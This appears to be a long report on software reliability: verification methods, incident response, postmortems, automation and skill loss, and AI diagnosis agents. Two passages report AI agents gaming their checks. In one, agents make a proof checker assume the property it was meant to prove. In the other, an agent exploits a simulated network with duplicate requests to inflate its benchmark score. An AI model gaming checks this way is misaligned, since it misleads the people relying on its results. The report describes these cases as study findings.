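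Antithesis offers its service as an automatic check on code written by AI agents. It can search a system's possible states well, but its advertised search of the "entire state space" can only be a sample for any sizable system. Thirty messages can arrive in about 2.7 × 10³² orders, and trying them all at a trillion runs a second would take eight trillion years. The systems it tests are also far smaller than Meta's, which has thousands of services. To simulate one of those services by itself, engineers would have to write stand-ins for the others, and the stand-ins would behave only as the engineers expect.

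### Random inputs, model checking and proof

Random input testing, or fuzzing, runs real code on generated inputs. A simulator usually does this too, but it also controls the order of events. Model checking examines a short formal description of the design, often written in the language TLA+, and tries every state that the description allows. The number of states grows quickly as servers are added. Three servers with ten states each have 1,000 combinations, and ten have 10 billion. A proof uses logic to cover every case at once.

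| Method | What engineers examine | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Real code | A sample of inputs | Failures that need a rare order of events |
| Deterministic simulation | Real code in a simulated world | A sample of inputs, faults and orders | Conditions the simulator leaves out |
| Model checking | A description of the design | Every state of a small system | Problems in larger systems, or in code that differs from the description |
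| Proof | A description or, with more work, the code | Every case that the assumptions allow | Wrong assumptions, or properties nobody stated |

Brooker and Desai write in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (2025) that AWS uses all four. Many of its engineers found TLA+ too much like mathematics, so teams also use P, a language that describes a system as state machines exchanging messages. When engineers redesigned the storage service S3 so that customers always read the latest version of their data, they removed several design bugs early by checking a P model.

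A correct design does not guarantee correct code. In 2023 AWS built PObserve, which compares logs from tests and live systems with the behaviour that the P model allows. Deterministic simulation tests the real code earlier. Engineers can use it to make a server fail at a chosen step or to replay a sequence of events that caused problems before.

AWS tests a database that spreads its data over many machines by generating random queries and comparing the answers with those of the older, ordinary version. Because the older version supplies the correct answers, nobody has to write an invariant for each query. AWS uses proof mainly for security boundaries, such as the one between a customer's virtual machine and the server it runs on. Amazon ran 733 fault-injection experiments on its shopping site before its 2024 Prime Day sale.

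Brooker and Desai do not report how many bugs each method finds. They list DynamoDB among the services whose teams use P, but the formal model of DynamoDB's DNS automation that Howard described dates from after the October 2025 outage. Brooker and Desai also concede that safety and liveness properties do not capture metastable failures well. To study these failures, AWS increasingly simulates queues and delays instead of the code, using tools that are still early-stage.

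### Specifications and proofs written by AI

Brooker and Desai expected language models to make these methods easier to adopt. By late 2026, AI could do much of the proving. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) translated existing TLA+ specifications into a language whose proofs a computer can check, and AI agents proved 3,094 properties. In a paired comparison, proving a property typically cost around $2. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro solved all 40 tasks in a separate test. The researchers needed safeguards against cheating, because an agent can satisfy the proof checker by telling it to assume what the agent was meant to prove.

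Models have more trouble writing the specification. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested them on writing TLA+ from descriptions in ordinary language. The best model's specification was correct 16% of the time, or 26% when the model was also given the names the checker expected. Even these scores may be too high, because the benchmark uses public specifications that models may have memorised, a possibility that *ALIAS* (2026) investigates. Newer models may do better, but people probably still have to decide which invariants matter and check that the specification matches what they meant.

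Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026), in *The End of Consensus Research?*, had an AI agent design a new consensus protocol (the rules by which replicas agree on the order of commands), program it and prove it correct. This took about 24 hours and $199 of computing. When the work included writes, the protocol's average response time was 12% to 33% shorter than the best alternative's. While working on proofs of older protocols, the system also found four apparently unreported flaws. One made a database carry out the same write twice after a client retried it.

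The proof covers a model of the new protocol, and a human expert had to check that the program matches it. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) removes the need for that check in simpler databases by proving the program itself, but it starts from a human-written specification, according to Burgelin and colleagues. Proofs of live systems remain uncommon. *Federated Formal Verification* (2026) lists widely used consensus software, including etcd's and TigerBeetle's, that has no published machine-checked proof of its code.

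The agent also exploited the simulated network, where each connection had its own random delay. It sent every request over two connections to the same server and used whichever copy arrived first. This improved its score, but on a real network the two connections would probably share many delays. The researchers noticed the trick and removed it before the final measurements.

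## Incident response and blameless postmortems

Defects that get past testing and staged release turn into incidents, which engineers have to end whether or not they understand them. Hochstein (2026), in *Dear researchers*, distinguishes incident response from debugging. Engineers debug to find the source of a fault and remove it for good, but during an incident they try to make the system healthy as fast as possible and will undo a recent change on much weaker evidence.

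### From alert to review

Suppose an online shop has just added a second payment provider. An incident might go like this:

1. At 14:00, payments through the new provider begin to fail. The alert for failed payments waits for ten minutes of errors, so it summons the on-call engineer at 14:10.
2. The engineer sees that a third of all payments are failing, declares an incident and becomes incident commander, the person who directs the response.
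3. Two changes went out in the past hour, a software release and a new group of settings. Nobody knows whether either is to blame, so the team reverses both. At 14:16 payments work again.
4. Engineers look for half-finished orders and make sure that nobody has paid twice.
5. Later that afternoon they find the cause, and the team writes a review.

Google's *Incident Response* divides the work among a commander, an operations lead, who works on the system, and a communications lead, who keeps everyone else informed. In a small incident, the commander can also handle communications. These roles let the people doing the repair concentrate on it and make them less likely to change the same thing at once. The roles help only after someone has declared an incident. Google describes a fault in its Home speakers where the team did not declare one early on and therefore lacked the tools for a quick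 response.

### Mitigation before diagnosis

In the example, the team stopped the harm before it knew the cause. *Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020) recommends preparing a few actions that work against many kinds of outage, such as restoring an earlier version of the software or data, adding servers, blocking a harmful query, or moving traffic to another site. Most importantly, "you don't need to fully understand your outage" to use them.

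Engineers need to know roughly what kind of failure they have before choosing a response. If a new release is causing errors, moving traffic to another site helps only until that site gets the release too. In Microsoft's gateway outage, rerouted traffic spread the failure. Like emergency access, these responses need regular practice, as Mace warns. They can also destroy evidence, since restarting a server erases its memory.

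Hochstein gives an example from the social network Bluesky. In April 2026 a new internal service was sending requests that each listed 15,000 to 20,000 items, and every item opened its own network connection. The servers ran out of ports, the numbers that tell connections apart. So many things were failing at once that engineers could not see where the connections came from. They changed the software to pick a random local address for each connection instead of always using the same one, which gave them about 16 million addresses to combine with the ports. At that point they understood only the port shortage, but that was enough to restore service. They removed this "insane" fix once they had found the real fault.

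Two studies of Microsoft's internal records show how often engineers restore service without repairing the code. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) examines 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams, and Satarin (2023) presents its figures in a talk of the same title. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines severe incidents in services such as Azure OpenAI up to February 2024.

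| How service returned | Teams | Generative-AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 22.4% | 15.2% |
| Change to infrastructure, such as more servers | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| Fix by an outside party | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| Configuration fix | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| Improvised fix | 11.8% | 22.4% |
| Code fix | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Recovery without intervention | 7.9% | 19.7% |

Code bugs caused 27% of the Teams incidents and 21.5% of the others, but in both studies engineers ended fewer than 8% of incidents by fixing code. About 79% of incidents in each study ended without a code or configuration fix.

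But a rollback may follow a full diagnosis, and an outside party may have fixed its own code. Neither study reports how often engineers knew the cause when service returned. In about 30% of the Teams incidents, engineers had already identified the cause when poor documentation, poor procedures or manual deployment steps delayed the repair. The 79% is therefore closer to an upper limit on how often operators restore service without understanding the failure. Ghosh and colleagues also left out about 35% of incidents because the postmortems were incomplete, and those may well include incidents that nobody ever explained.

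Operators also have to notice a problem before they can restore service. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services and 13.7% in its other cloud services. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the services being new and to their monitors being adapted from older ones. Some faults are hard for monitors to detect because the service returns a bad answer without an error. The generative-AI incidents took 1.12 units of time to mitigate on average, compared with 0.65 for the others (Microsoft does not disclose the unit).

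Sometimes the best mitigation is to wait. Goedecke believes, from experience of incident calls, that well over half of incidents would have ended just as soon without intervention, and that hasty action often makes them worse. In one example, an engineer empties an overloaded queue and deletes billing jobs that nothing will recreate. The Microsoft figures for unaided recovery are much lower, but they cover severe incidents and exclude any that someone successfully intervened in before they could recover unaided.

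### The blameless postmortem

A postmortem is a written record of an incident, its effects, the response, its causes and the repairs meant to prevent a recurrence. Google Cloud's *Conduct thorough postmortems* says the goal is to learn from mistakes rather than assign blame. According to Google's *Postmortem Culture*, senior engineers review the draft for completeness, depth of analysis and the priority of the repairs. The company then shares it as widely as is useful.

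John Allspaw of Etsy explained blameless postmortems in a 2012 essay, reposted on Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Engineers whose actions contributed to an incident describe what they did and when, what they saw, what they expected and what they had assumed, without fear of punishment. Allspaw argues that punishment starts a cycle in which engineers stop trusting managers and withhold details. Managers then know less about how people really work, and colleagues don't hear about latent defects, which leads to more errors and more punishment.

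This argument is plausible because the engineer is often the only person who knows what they were thinking, but the essay doesn't test it. A software manager commenting under the repost describes a review in which staff began to explore what had gone wrong only after they stopped fearing a witch hunt.

Reviewers also have to allow for hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Suppose an alert goes off 200 times a year and precedes an outage once. An engineer who ignores it every time is right 199 times, but a reviewer who starts from the outage sees a clear warning that somebody ignored. Allspaw accepts that the bias will not go away, and asks reviewers to find out why an action made sense at the time instead of listing what people should have done. *Keeping a journal to fight creeping determinism* (another name for hindsight bias) suggests a written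 record, since notes made beforehand do not change with the outcome.

### One incident written up twice

The shop's payments failed because of a timeout. A review that looks for somebody to blame might read:

> The root cause was human error. An engineer set the new provider's timeout to 5 milliseconds instead of 5 seconds without checking the documentation. We have retrained the engineer and reminded everyone to check units.

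A blameless review of the same incident might read:

> The engineer entered 5, meaning seconds, because the other eleven timeouts in the file are in seconds, but this one is in milliseconds. A colleague who reviewed the change also read it as seconds. The program that checks settings accepts any positive number. Settings reach every server at once, and the payment alert waits ten minutes before it fires. The repairs, each with an owner and a date, are to put units in the names of settings, reject payment timeouts below 100 milliseconds, release settings in stages, and alert after two minutes.

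The first review leaves the misleading file in place for the next engineer who adds a timeout. The checking program from the second review would reject the mistake, and even if it didn't, the faster alert would have cut this outage from 16 minutes to eight. The second review also depends on the engineer's honesty. An engineer who expected punishment could have called the 5 a typing error, and nobody would have looked at the other eleven timeouts.

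### Root cause and contributing factors

A review can be blameless and still name a single root cause, such as the missing unit. Critics of root cause analysis also object to naming a single cause, because removing any one of several conditions might have prevented the outage.

The best evidence for their view comes from Microsoft. For *AutoARTS*, Dogga, Bansal and colleagues spent more than four person-years reading the records of 2,051 severe Azure incidents. Over 75% had more than one contributing factor, and the average was about 3.6. In one incident, a customer sent 60 times the load that a service could handle. The original review gave the cause as "Service – Load Threshold". Dogga and colleagues also found that nothing limited the customer's requests, failed requests did not release their resources, no monitor caught the early symptoms, and the team could not see its metrics because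 they were stored alongside the failing service.

These counts depend on how far investigators look. They could always add another factor, such as the decision not to hire a tester, and naming a single root cause also means deciding where to stop. Managers can count single labels and use the totals to decide where to spend money, but the totals are only as accurate as the labels. Dogga and colleagues checked 1,241 reviews and found that 29% of the labels were wrong. They give each incident several labels, which can still be counted.

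Google still uses the term "root cause", and its reviewers ask whether the analysis goes deep enough. But *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017), also from Google, says that an outage with several contributing causes needs a plan with several dimensions. The two camps may not differ much in practice. *Tales from the VOID* (Nash, 2022) raises the more serious objection that root cause analysis can make people less willing to admit mistakes. The first review of the payment failure would probably have that effect.

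### Do the repairs happen?

A postmortem can prevent a repeat only if somebody acts on it. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (2024) identified 50 lessons in incident reports and found a planned action for 29 of them.

*Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (Pope and Sillito, 2026) follows such plans at Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia and publishes its own engineering records. Wikimedia's 477 incident reports from 2015 to 2024 list 1,362 repair items. About 30% of the items did not link to any tracked work, so it is hard to check whether anyone did them. Of the 810 tasks that the reports did link to, engineers had completed 72.6% by spring 2025 and abandoned 10.9%, and the rest were still open. The completion rate was lower, at 61.6%, for a sample of Wikimedia's other tasks, mostly because more of those turned out to be duplicates or invalid.

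The median repair task took 68 days to close, compared with 29 for other work, and a quarter of repair tasks took more than 447 days. Apart from a few emergencies, giving a task a higher priority did not make it finish sooner. Some repairs needed long investigation, which suggests that the postmortem had not fully explained the incident. Others were forgotten because they had no clear owner.

Pope and Sillito followed each repair only until it entered the code, so they do not know whether the repairs worked. None of these studies compares the number of repeat incidents before and after a company adopts blameless reviews. Repeats are hard to count because an incident seldom recurs exactly. Two outages with different root causes may share a factor, such as a missing alert, and a company that records only one cause for each will not notice. Dogga and colleagues found detection problems in 61%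 of the Azure incidents they studied, so at least one kind of weakness was recurring there. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) reports that the companies known for their postmortems publish their policies but rarely show whether the postmortems lead to lasting learning.

### Average repair time

Many companies instead track mean time to resolve (MTTR), the total length of all incidents divided by their number. Suppose a team has 19 incidents of 30 minutes and one of ten hours. Its MTTR is 58.5 minutes. The next year the team handles every kind of incident 10% faster, but happens to have two long ones:

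(18 × 27 + 2 × 540) / 20 = 78.3 minutes

The average rises by a third although the team has improved.

*Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, uses simulation to test whether average incident duration reliably shows improvement. The simulation draws two groups of incidents at random from a company's records, shortens every incident in one group by 10%, and compares the averages. *What are MTTx metrics good for?*, by Blameless, a company that sells incident software, quotes the results for three companies. The average got worse in 38%, 40% and 20% of the runs, even though the incidents were shortened every time. Davidovič concludes that such averages are "poorly suited for decision making or trend analysis".

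Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) goes further and holds that trends in MTTR convey no useful information at all. The essay's author believes that incident lengths follow a power law, in which the chance that an incident lasts longer than x is:

P(length > x) = (m / x)^α

Here m is the shortest possible length. If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and the average settles very slowly as incidents accumulate. If α is 1 or less, there is no finite average. This is an approximation, since real incidents end, but the average for a company with a few dozen incidents a year is nearly as unreliable. Chen and colleagues' comparison of mitigation times is more reliable because it uses hundreds of thousands of incidents.

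The length of an incident is a poor measure of the responders' skill, even within one company. Surfing Complexity's *TTR* (2024) cites Allspaw's point that a long repair may be a hard incident handled well or an easy one handled badly. Length is also hard to average. The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of public incident reports, covered 1,803 reports in its 2021 study, which found that a few very long incidents distort the mean, according to ITOps Times. By 2022 the database held nearly 10,000 incidents, and Verica found no correlation between an incident's length and its severity, though companies define severity differently, which would hide some of any real relationship.

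Changes in MTTR are weak evidence of whether postmortems work. Completed repairs are easier to count, but a team can improve that number by planning only easy ones.

### Selective reports and accountability

Public reports cover mainly severe incidents, and they often explain little. *CloudIR-Bench* found that many contained little more than a statement that the problem was over. Hochstein listed nine outages that made the news in one week of November 2026. For four of them, at Anthropic, United, JPMorgan Chase and Marriott, almost nothing was public about how the failure happened.

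The company at fault writes the public report, and may do so with customers, regulators and lawsuits in mind. Internal reviews partly avoid this problem because the people who write them have less reason to protect the company's reputation, and Dogga and colleagues could question the teams involved. But the people writing internal reviews may still want to protect their own team, and customers deciding whether to trust the company cannot read them.

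Critics also worry that without blame, nobody is accountable. Allspaw replies that engineers are "not at all 'off the hook'", because they have to explain what happened and help prevent it from happening again. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this "forward-looking accountability". This is a good answer for engineers, but it doesn't settle how to hold a manager accountable for knowing about a hazard and repeatedly postponing the repair. Pope and Sillito summarise earlier research on workplace safety, which found that planned actions often fail for lack of an owner, time or urgency. A company can promise not to punish people for what they reveal in a review and still hold a named manager to a deadline for each repair.

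## Automation surprises and the loss of operators' skill

Engineers learn to handle incidents largely by handling them. When a company automates its routine repairs, its engineers get less of this practice, but they still have to take over when the automation fails.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The argument goes roughly like this:

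1. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate. The plant's staff get the remaining tasks, mainly watching the automation and taking over when something unusual happens.
2. To take over, they need to know how the plant behaves and what it is doing at that moment.
3. People gain and keep this knowledge by running the plant. They forget what they seldom use, and classroom teaching without practice does not stick.
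4. Automation therefore removes the practice that the remaining tasks require.
5. Those tasks are also harder than average, because staff take over only when something is wrong.

Operators need time as well as skill to understand what a plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that staff who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An on-call engineer woken by an alert doesn't get that time.

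Watching the automation is no easier. After about half an hour, people can no longer keep their attention on a display where little happens. Staff also cannot check a computer's decisions as they happen if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people.

The loss may take years to show. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand and can rely on that experience, but their successors never had it. Bainbridge cites experiments on attention and on the difference between experienced and inexperienced staff, but no study that tested the same people before and after automation. Some of Bainbridge's argument is about physical skills, such as the timing of control movements, which matter little in a data centre, but the points about diagnosis apply more directly.

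### The arithmetic of practice

Suppose ten engineers share 200 incidents a year, or 20 each. If automation handles 99% of them, two are left, and each engineer handles one every five years on average. If those two go to engineers at random, the chance that a particular engineer gets none in five years is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

If the automation handles the 198 easiest incidents, engineers still face the hard ones as often as before. But they no longer get the practice of handling about 99 easy incidents each between hard ones, which taught them which tools work and what normal readings look like.

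Automation can still be well worth it. If it cuts each easy incident from 30 minutes to one, it saves about 96 hours of disruption a year. If lack of practice lengthens each of the two hard incidents from three hours to six, that adds only six hours. Total disruption falls by about 90 hours, but the longest outages get longer, and those may do disproportionate harm.

### Automation surprises

Before David Woods led the researchers at the STELLA workshop, he studied airline pilots with Nadine Sarter. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, define an automation surprise as a situation in which the automatic flight system surprises the crew by what it does or fails to do. Pilots described such moments with questions like "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?", and also wanted to know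 what it would do next.

Automation is most likely to surprise its users when it acts without an immediate instruction, they have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives them little feedback. Flight crews usually discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, for example when the aircraft flies through the altitude at which they expected it to level off. By then they may have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter base these findings on surveys, simulator sessions and incident reports, and say that most such misunderstandings have no serious consequences.

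Self-healing infrastructure, which restarts programs, replaces servers and adds capacity automatically, can easily meet all three conditions. It can also hide early warnings. Suppose a service needs 100 servers at its daily peak, and its autoscaler, the program that adjusts the number of servers, may use up to 250. A faulty release doubles the processor time each request needs. The autoscaler adds 100 servers, and users notice nothing. Before the release, traffic could have grown by 150% before the service reached its server limit, but now it can grow by only 25%. A month later, traffic rises by 30% and the service fails. The on-call engineer sees the extra traffic but not the old defect that used up the spare capacity.

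Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, and recommended that the automation also monitor what it controls for unusual movements. For the autoscaler, engineers could set an alert on the number of servers per thousand requests. An alert on the number of automatic restarts would expose a memory leak.

Automation can also counteract a repair. If an engineer stops a program that is corrupting data, a supervisor program may restart it within seconds. *Quick thoughts on the GCP europe-west2-b outage* also describes such a case in Google's London outage, where controllers blocked the staff's attempt to switch the power supply.

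Google gives another example in an account of its automation first published about a decade ago. Engineers had set up a large Bigtable database not to use the first disk in each machine. A year later, some automation took an unused first disk to mean that a machine held no data and could safely be wiped, and it wiped the entire cluster. Google had live copies elsewhere, so it did not lose the data.

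The same account describes a loss of expertise at Google. New engineers used to learn how services worked by setting them up in new clusters. To speed up the setup, many teams handed it to a central team, which ran automation that the service teams had written. More than a thousand changes a day affected the systems, and the automation gradually stopped matching them. The people who ran into its bugs were no longer experts on the services, and the decline took a while to slow the work noticeably. Google eventually made each service's own team responsible for the automation again.

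Google cites Bainbridge and adds that manual controls may disappear along with operators' skill. AWS had a similar problem in October 2025, when many of its repair tools relied on some of the automation that had failed.

### Measured effects on skill

Google's account is a description by experienced engineers, not a measurement of skill. Researchers have better measurements from programming, where they have tested what people learn when AI helps them.

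*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Anthropic with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. Half could use an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The researchers relied on screen recordings to enforce the rules because, in an early pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI had used it.

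The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. (The paper calls this 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27.) It was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI had met more errors and had to fix them themselves. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
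| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the better programmers may have asked better questions. The experiment also tests how well people learn a new skill in about an hour, not whether they lose an old one over years, so it is more relevant to Bainbridge's second generation, who never learned to run the plant by hand.

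In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment, though not a replication, in which 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent's users built more accurate games in less time, but understood their own code much less well. When they then had to extend the game without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group, despite starting from better code.

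In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who worked without AI accurately recalled a line of their code straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who used AI. In a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Recalling a line is a narrow test, since engineers can look code up.

Other results are less worrying. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines 23 studies of programming and finds a moderate gain in productivity but no significant effect on learning. The estimate for learning is slightly positive, with a range from a small loss to a moderate gain. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help made no difference to how well people understood code. It slowed their reactions, a measure of mental workload, by 11.2%, although they did not report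 a higher workload. That extra load might matter more for an engineer under pressure in an incident.

Programmers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that when they worked with AI, they read documentation, stepped through code in a debugger and talked problems through with colleagues less often. They also reported losing track more often of what their code was supposed to do, but finding and fixing bugs about as much as before.

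Together, these studies make it likely that people who hand a task over completely learn less from it. None tested on-call engineers or followed anyone through years of automated operations, so the size of the loss in a cloud company could be quite different.

### Departures of experienced staff

A company can also lose skill when people leave. If 15% of engineers leave each year, fewer than half of those who worked on an outage are still there five years later. Buyouts and layoffs speed this up, and critics have blamed them for making recent outages at Amazon and Microsoft worse.

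During the Microsoft outage of November 2026, Al Jazeera quoted a commentator named Goodwins as saying that "all the experienced people, the people who built the stuff up, have left" (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *Microsoft Outage*). The passage gives no figures and does not identify anyone whose absence delayed the repair. Goodwins also said that waiting traffic swamped the restarted servers, which would have made recovery slow even for an experienced team.

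Microsoft called the outage a technical issue unrelated to a cyberattack or AI, and traced it to the July update. The statements Tsai collects do not mention staffing. Heer (2026), in *The Microsoft Outage Is a Warning for the World*, considers it plausible that buyouts, layoffs and a move to AI-based development contributed, but says it is too early to know. Heer also doubts that a review by Microsoft could settle the question, since the company sells AI tools for software development and has an interest in ruling them out as a cause.

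AWS blames its October 2025 outage on a race condition in its DNS automation. Some details are consistent with a loss of knowledge but don't establish it. Later changes had broken a design that was originally correct, but long-serving engineers also make mistakes when they change old code. Engineers also had no established procedure for recovering EC2's server leases, perhaps only because nobody had seen that failure before.

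The claim is reasonable but unproven for both companies. Better evidence would be a record of responders looking for knowledge that a former colleague had, or a comparison of repair times between teams that lost many people and similar teams that did not.

### Drills, rotation and manual operation

Bainbridge suggests letting staff run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. Google now does something similar in London, where site staff practise the emergency power procedure twice a shift. In the example with ten engineers, if people handled one in ten of the easy incidents, each engineer would get about two a year.

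For some tasks, engineers would have to practise on a copy, because doing the work by hand on the live system would disrupt users too much. When Google's advertising database ran on older automation, moving it to a new main server by hand took 30 to 90 minutes. A newer program did it in under 30 seconds 95% of the time. If the database were down throughout, one slow manual move could exceed the 52.56 minutes of downtime a year that a 99.99% availability target allows.

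Rotating on-call duty doesn't increase the total amount of practice available. With two incidents a year and ten engineers, each engineer handles one every five years. A smaller rota would give each person more practice, but also more nights on call. If four colleagues follow each incident along with the engineer who handles it, each of the ten sees one a year. Watching is probably less useful than doing, since Bainbridge argues that operators' knowledge develops through use and feedback.

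Drills give engineers practice, but they take time. A monthly drill for each of the ten engineers adds up to 120 drills a year, or 240 hours if each takes an hour for the engineer and an hour for an organiser. If the easy incidents used to take an hour each, automating them saved 198 hours. The drills would take more working time than the automation saved, although the company's users would still benefit from faster repairs. Bainbridge calls this perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the most training. Companies tend to provide less training instead. Airline training managers told Woods and Sarter about pressure to cut training, and when training methods improved, airlines used them to reach the same standard in less time.

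Drills also carry risks. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test that caused a real outage, which lasted longer because nobody had tested the procedure for reversing the test. Staff cannot rehearse a fault that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies, using rare faults that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. Written procedures are not enough, because they cannot cover every fault and staff have to use their own judgement for the rest.

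### Do new skills replace old ones?

The Google paper *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, rejects much of this concern. It argues that trying to preserve manual skills that cannot keep up with the scale of the work is "counterproductive", and that engineers should instead learn to design limits for AI agents, choose the data for testing them, and oversee their behaviour.

Some manual skills are plainly not worth keeping. Thousands of Google's machines fail and go for repair every day without any work by its reliability engineers, and relearning how to manage each one by hand would be pointless. Engineers who write automation also gain a deep understanding of the process they automate, but their successors may not unless they have to change the automation.

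But Google's design still relies on the older skills. Its incident agent passes a case to a person if it cannot find the cause or if the case falls outside its safe limits, and a person must approve riskier repairs. Experts also verify the records of correct repairs that Google uses to test the agent. Someone who has rarely diagnosed an outage would struggle with all these tasks. Google's experiments measure how fast engineers restore service with AI help, so they do not show how well engineers manage without it.

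A company can safely let its operators lose a skill once none of their remaining tasks require it. Google's engineers probably no longer need to know how to choose a server for each program, but they still need to know how to diagnose an unfamiliar outage.

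## Machine learning and language models in incident response

Operators now give some of the work of an incident to software. AIOps is the use of machine learning, including language models, to detect, diagnose or repair incidents. It covers four tasks, and a tool that does one of them well may do another badly:

- detecting anomalies: noticing that a measurement is unusual;
- grouping alerts: working out which alerts belong to the same incident;
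- finding the cause: identifying the faulty part and what is wrong with it;
- acting: changing the live system to end the harm.

### False alarms

A detector that checks 10,000 healthy measurements a minute and wrongly flags 1% of them raises 100 false alarms a minute, or 144,000 a day. If two faults a day each set off 50 correct alarms, fewer than one alarm in a thousand is correct. To raise only one false alarm a day, the detector would have to wrongly flag only one measurement in 14.4 million.

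The detector could wait for three unusual readings in a row before raising an alarm. If its errors were independent, that would leave about 14 false alarms a day and delay real alarms by only two minutes. But a sale or public holiday can make thousands of readings unusual for hours, so waiting helps much less.

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, got many false alarms when a single user caused a one-off jump in a customer's traffic. The detector described in Atlassian's *Catching and mitigating performance regressions at scale in Jira Cloud* therefore leaves out any user who makes more than 10% of a customer's requests of a given type. It then compares the day's 90th-percentile response time with that customer's own history, and groups similar results before it alerts anyone. The filter probably also hides some faults that affect only very heavy users.

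### Grouping alerts at Atlassian

When a database slows down, every service that calls it slows down too, and each may set off its own alert. In *Automating root cause analysis at scale* (CNCF, 2026), Atlassian describes its system for tracing such alerts to their cause. Separate detectors monitor metrics, logs and traces, and report anomalies in a common format. The system then groups anomalies that occur close together in time and arranges them using a dependency graph built from traces. If the front end, the orders service and the database are all slow, the graph shows that the first two depend on the database, so the database is the most likely cause.

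The system gives engineers a ranked list of possible causes, each with a short explanation that cites specific traces and measurements. Engineers accept, reject or refine each one, and Atlassian uses their answers to adjust the ranking.

Atlassian's current system mostly uses ordinary statistics. The company first wanted a complex machine-learning model for every kind of telemetry, but found that simple measures, such as distance from the median, worked surprisingly well and were easier to debug. The analysis runs once per incident, though Atlassian is exploring a language-model agent that could ask for more telemetry and revise its list. It has published no accuracy figures for the current system.

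### A diagnosis agent at Kuaishou

In an agent, a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a query, and uses the result to choose the next one. A diagnosis agent typically looks up similar past incidents, queries telemetry, forms hypotheses about the cause and ranks them. It has to choose its queries carefully because the telemetry can be far larger than a current model can read at once. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports about 2 gigabytes of telemetry per half hour in one public collection of failures.

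Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KRCA*, describe an agent system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company with more than 200,000 microservices. It narrows the search before a language model does anything:

1. KRCA starts from the type of call that set off the alert and examines the calls that it makes to other services. It scores each one, mainly on whether its failures or delays rise and fall with those of its caller. It drops calls that score below 0.8 and follows the rest downstream until three suspicious services remain.
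2. For each service, it finds unusual metrics and links them in a graph of possible causes and effects. Fixed rules limit the links. For example, a jump in traffic can overload a processor and slow responses, but slow responses cannot be the cause of the overload.
3. A main agent retrieves up to three relevant records of past failures or lessons from them. It then assigns links in the graph to nine specialist agents, for subjects such as traffic and processors, which query telemetry for evidence for or against each link.
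4. The main agent removes links that the evidence contradicts, looks for missing ones, and writes a report naming the most likely service and type of failure.

Starting from a type of call matters because a service's totals can hide a fault. One Kuaishou service received 680,000 calls a second of one type and 1,600 of another. If 90% of the second type fail, more than 99% of the service's calls still succeed.

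In a test on 300 past failures, KRCA ranked the right service first in 88% of cases and the right type of failure first in 79%. The best alternative agent, with the same tools and records, scored 57% and 47%. KRCA's score for the right service fell to 64% without the narrowing in step 1 and to 81% without the memory of past failures, so much of its accuracy came from structure that engineers had built around the language models. The choice of models also mattered, since the same score fell to 70% with a cheaper pair.

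Between October 2025 and March 2026, KRCA identified both the service and the type of failure correctly in 82% of 483 live incidents. The average time to find a cause fell from 52 minutes to 11.8. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements or a different mix of incidents may explain part of the fall. Accuracy was measured against reviews by the engineers responsible, who had probably already read KRCA's reports.

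The size of the improvement is plausible, though. Suppose engineers take T minutes to find a cause by hand and t minutes to get and check the agent's answer, which is right with probability p. If they start again by hand whenever it is wrong, the average is:

average time = t + (1 − p) × T

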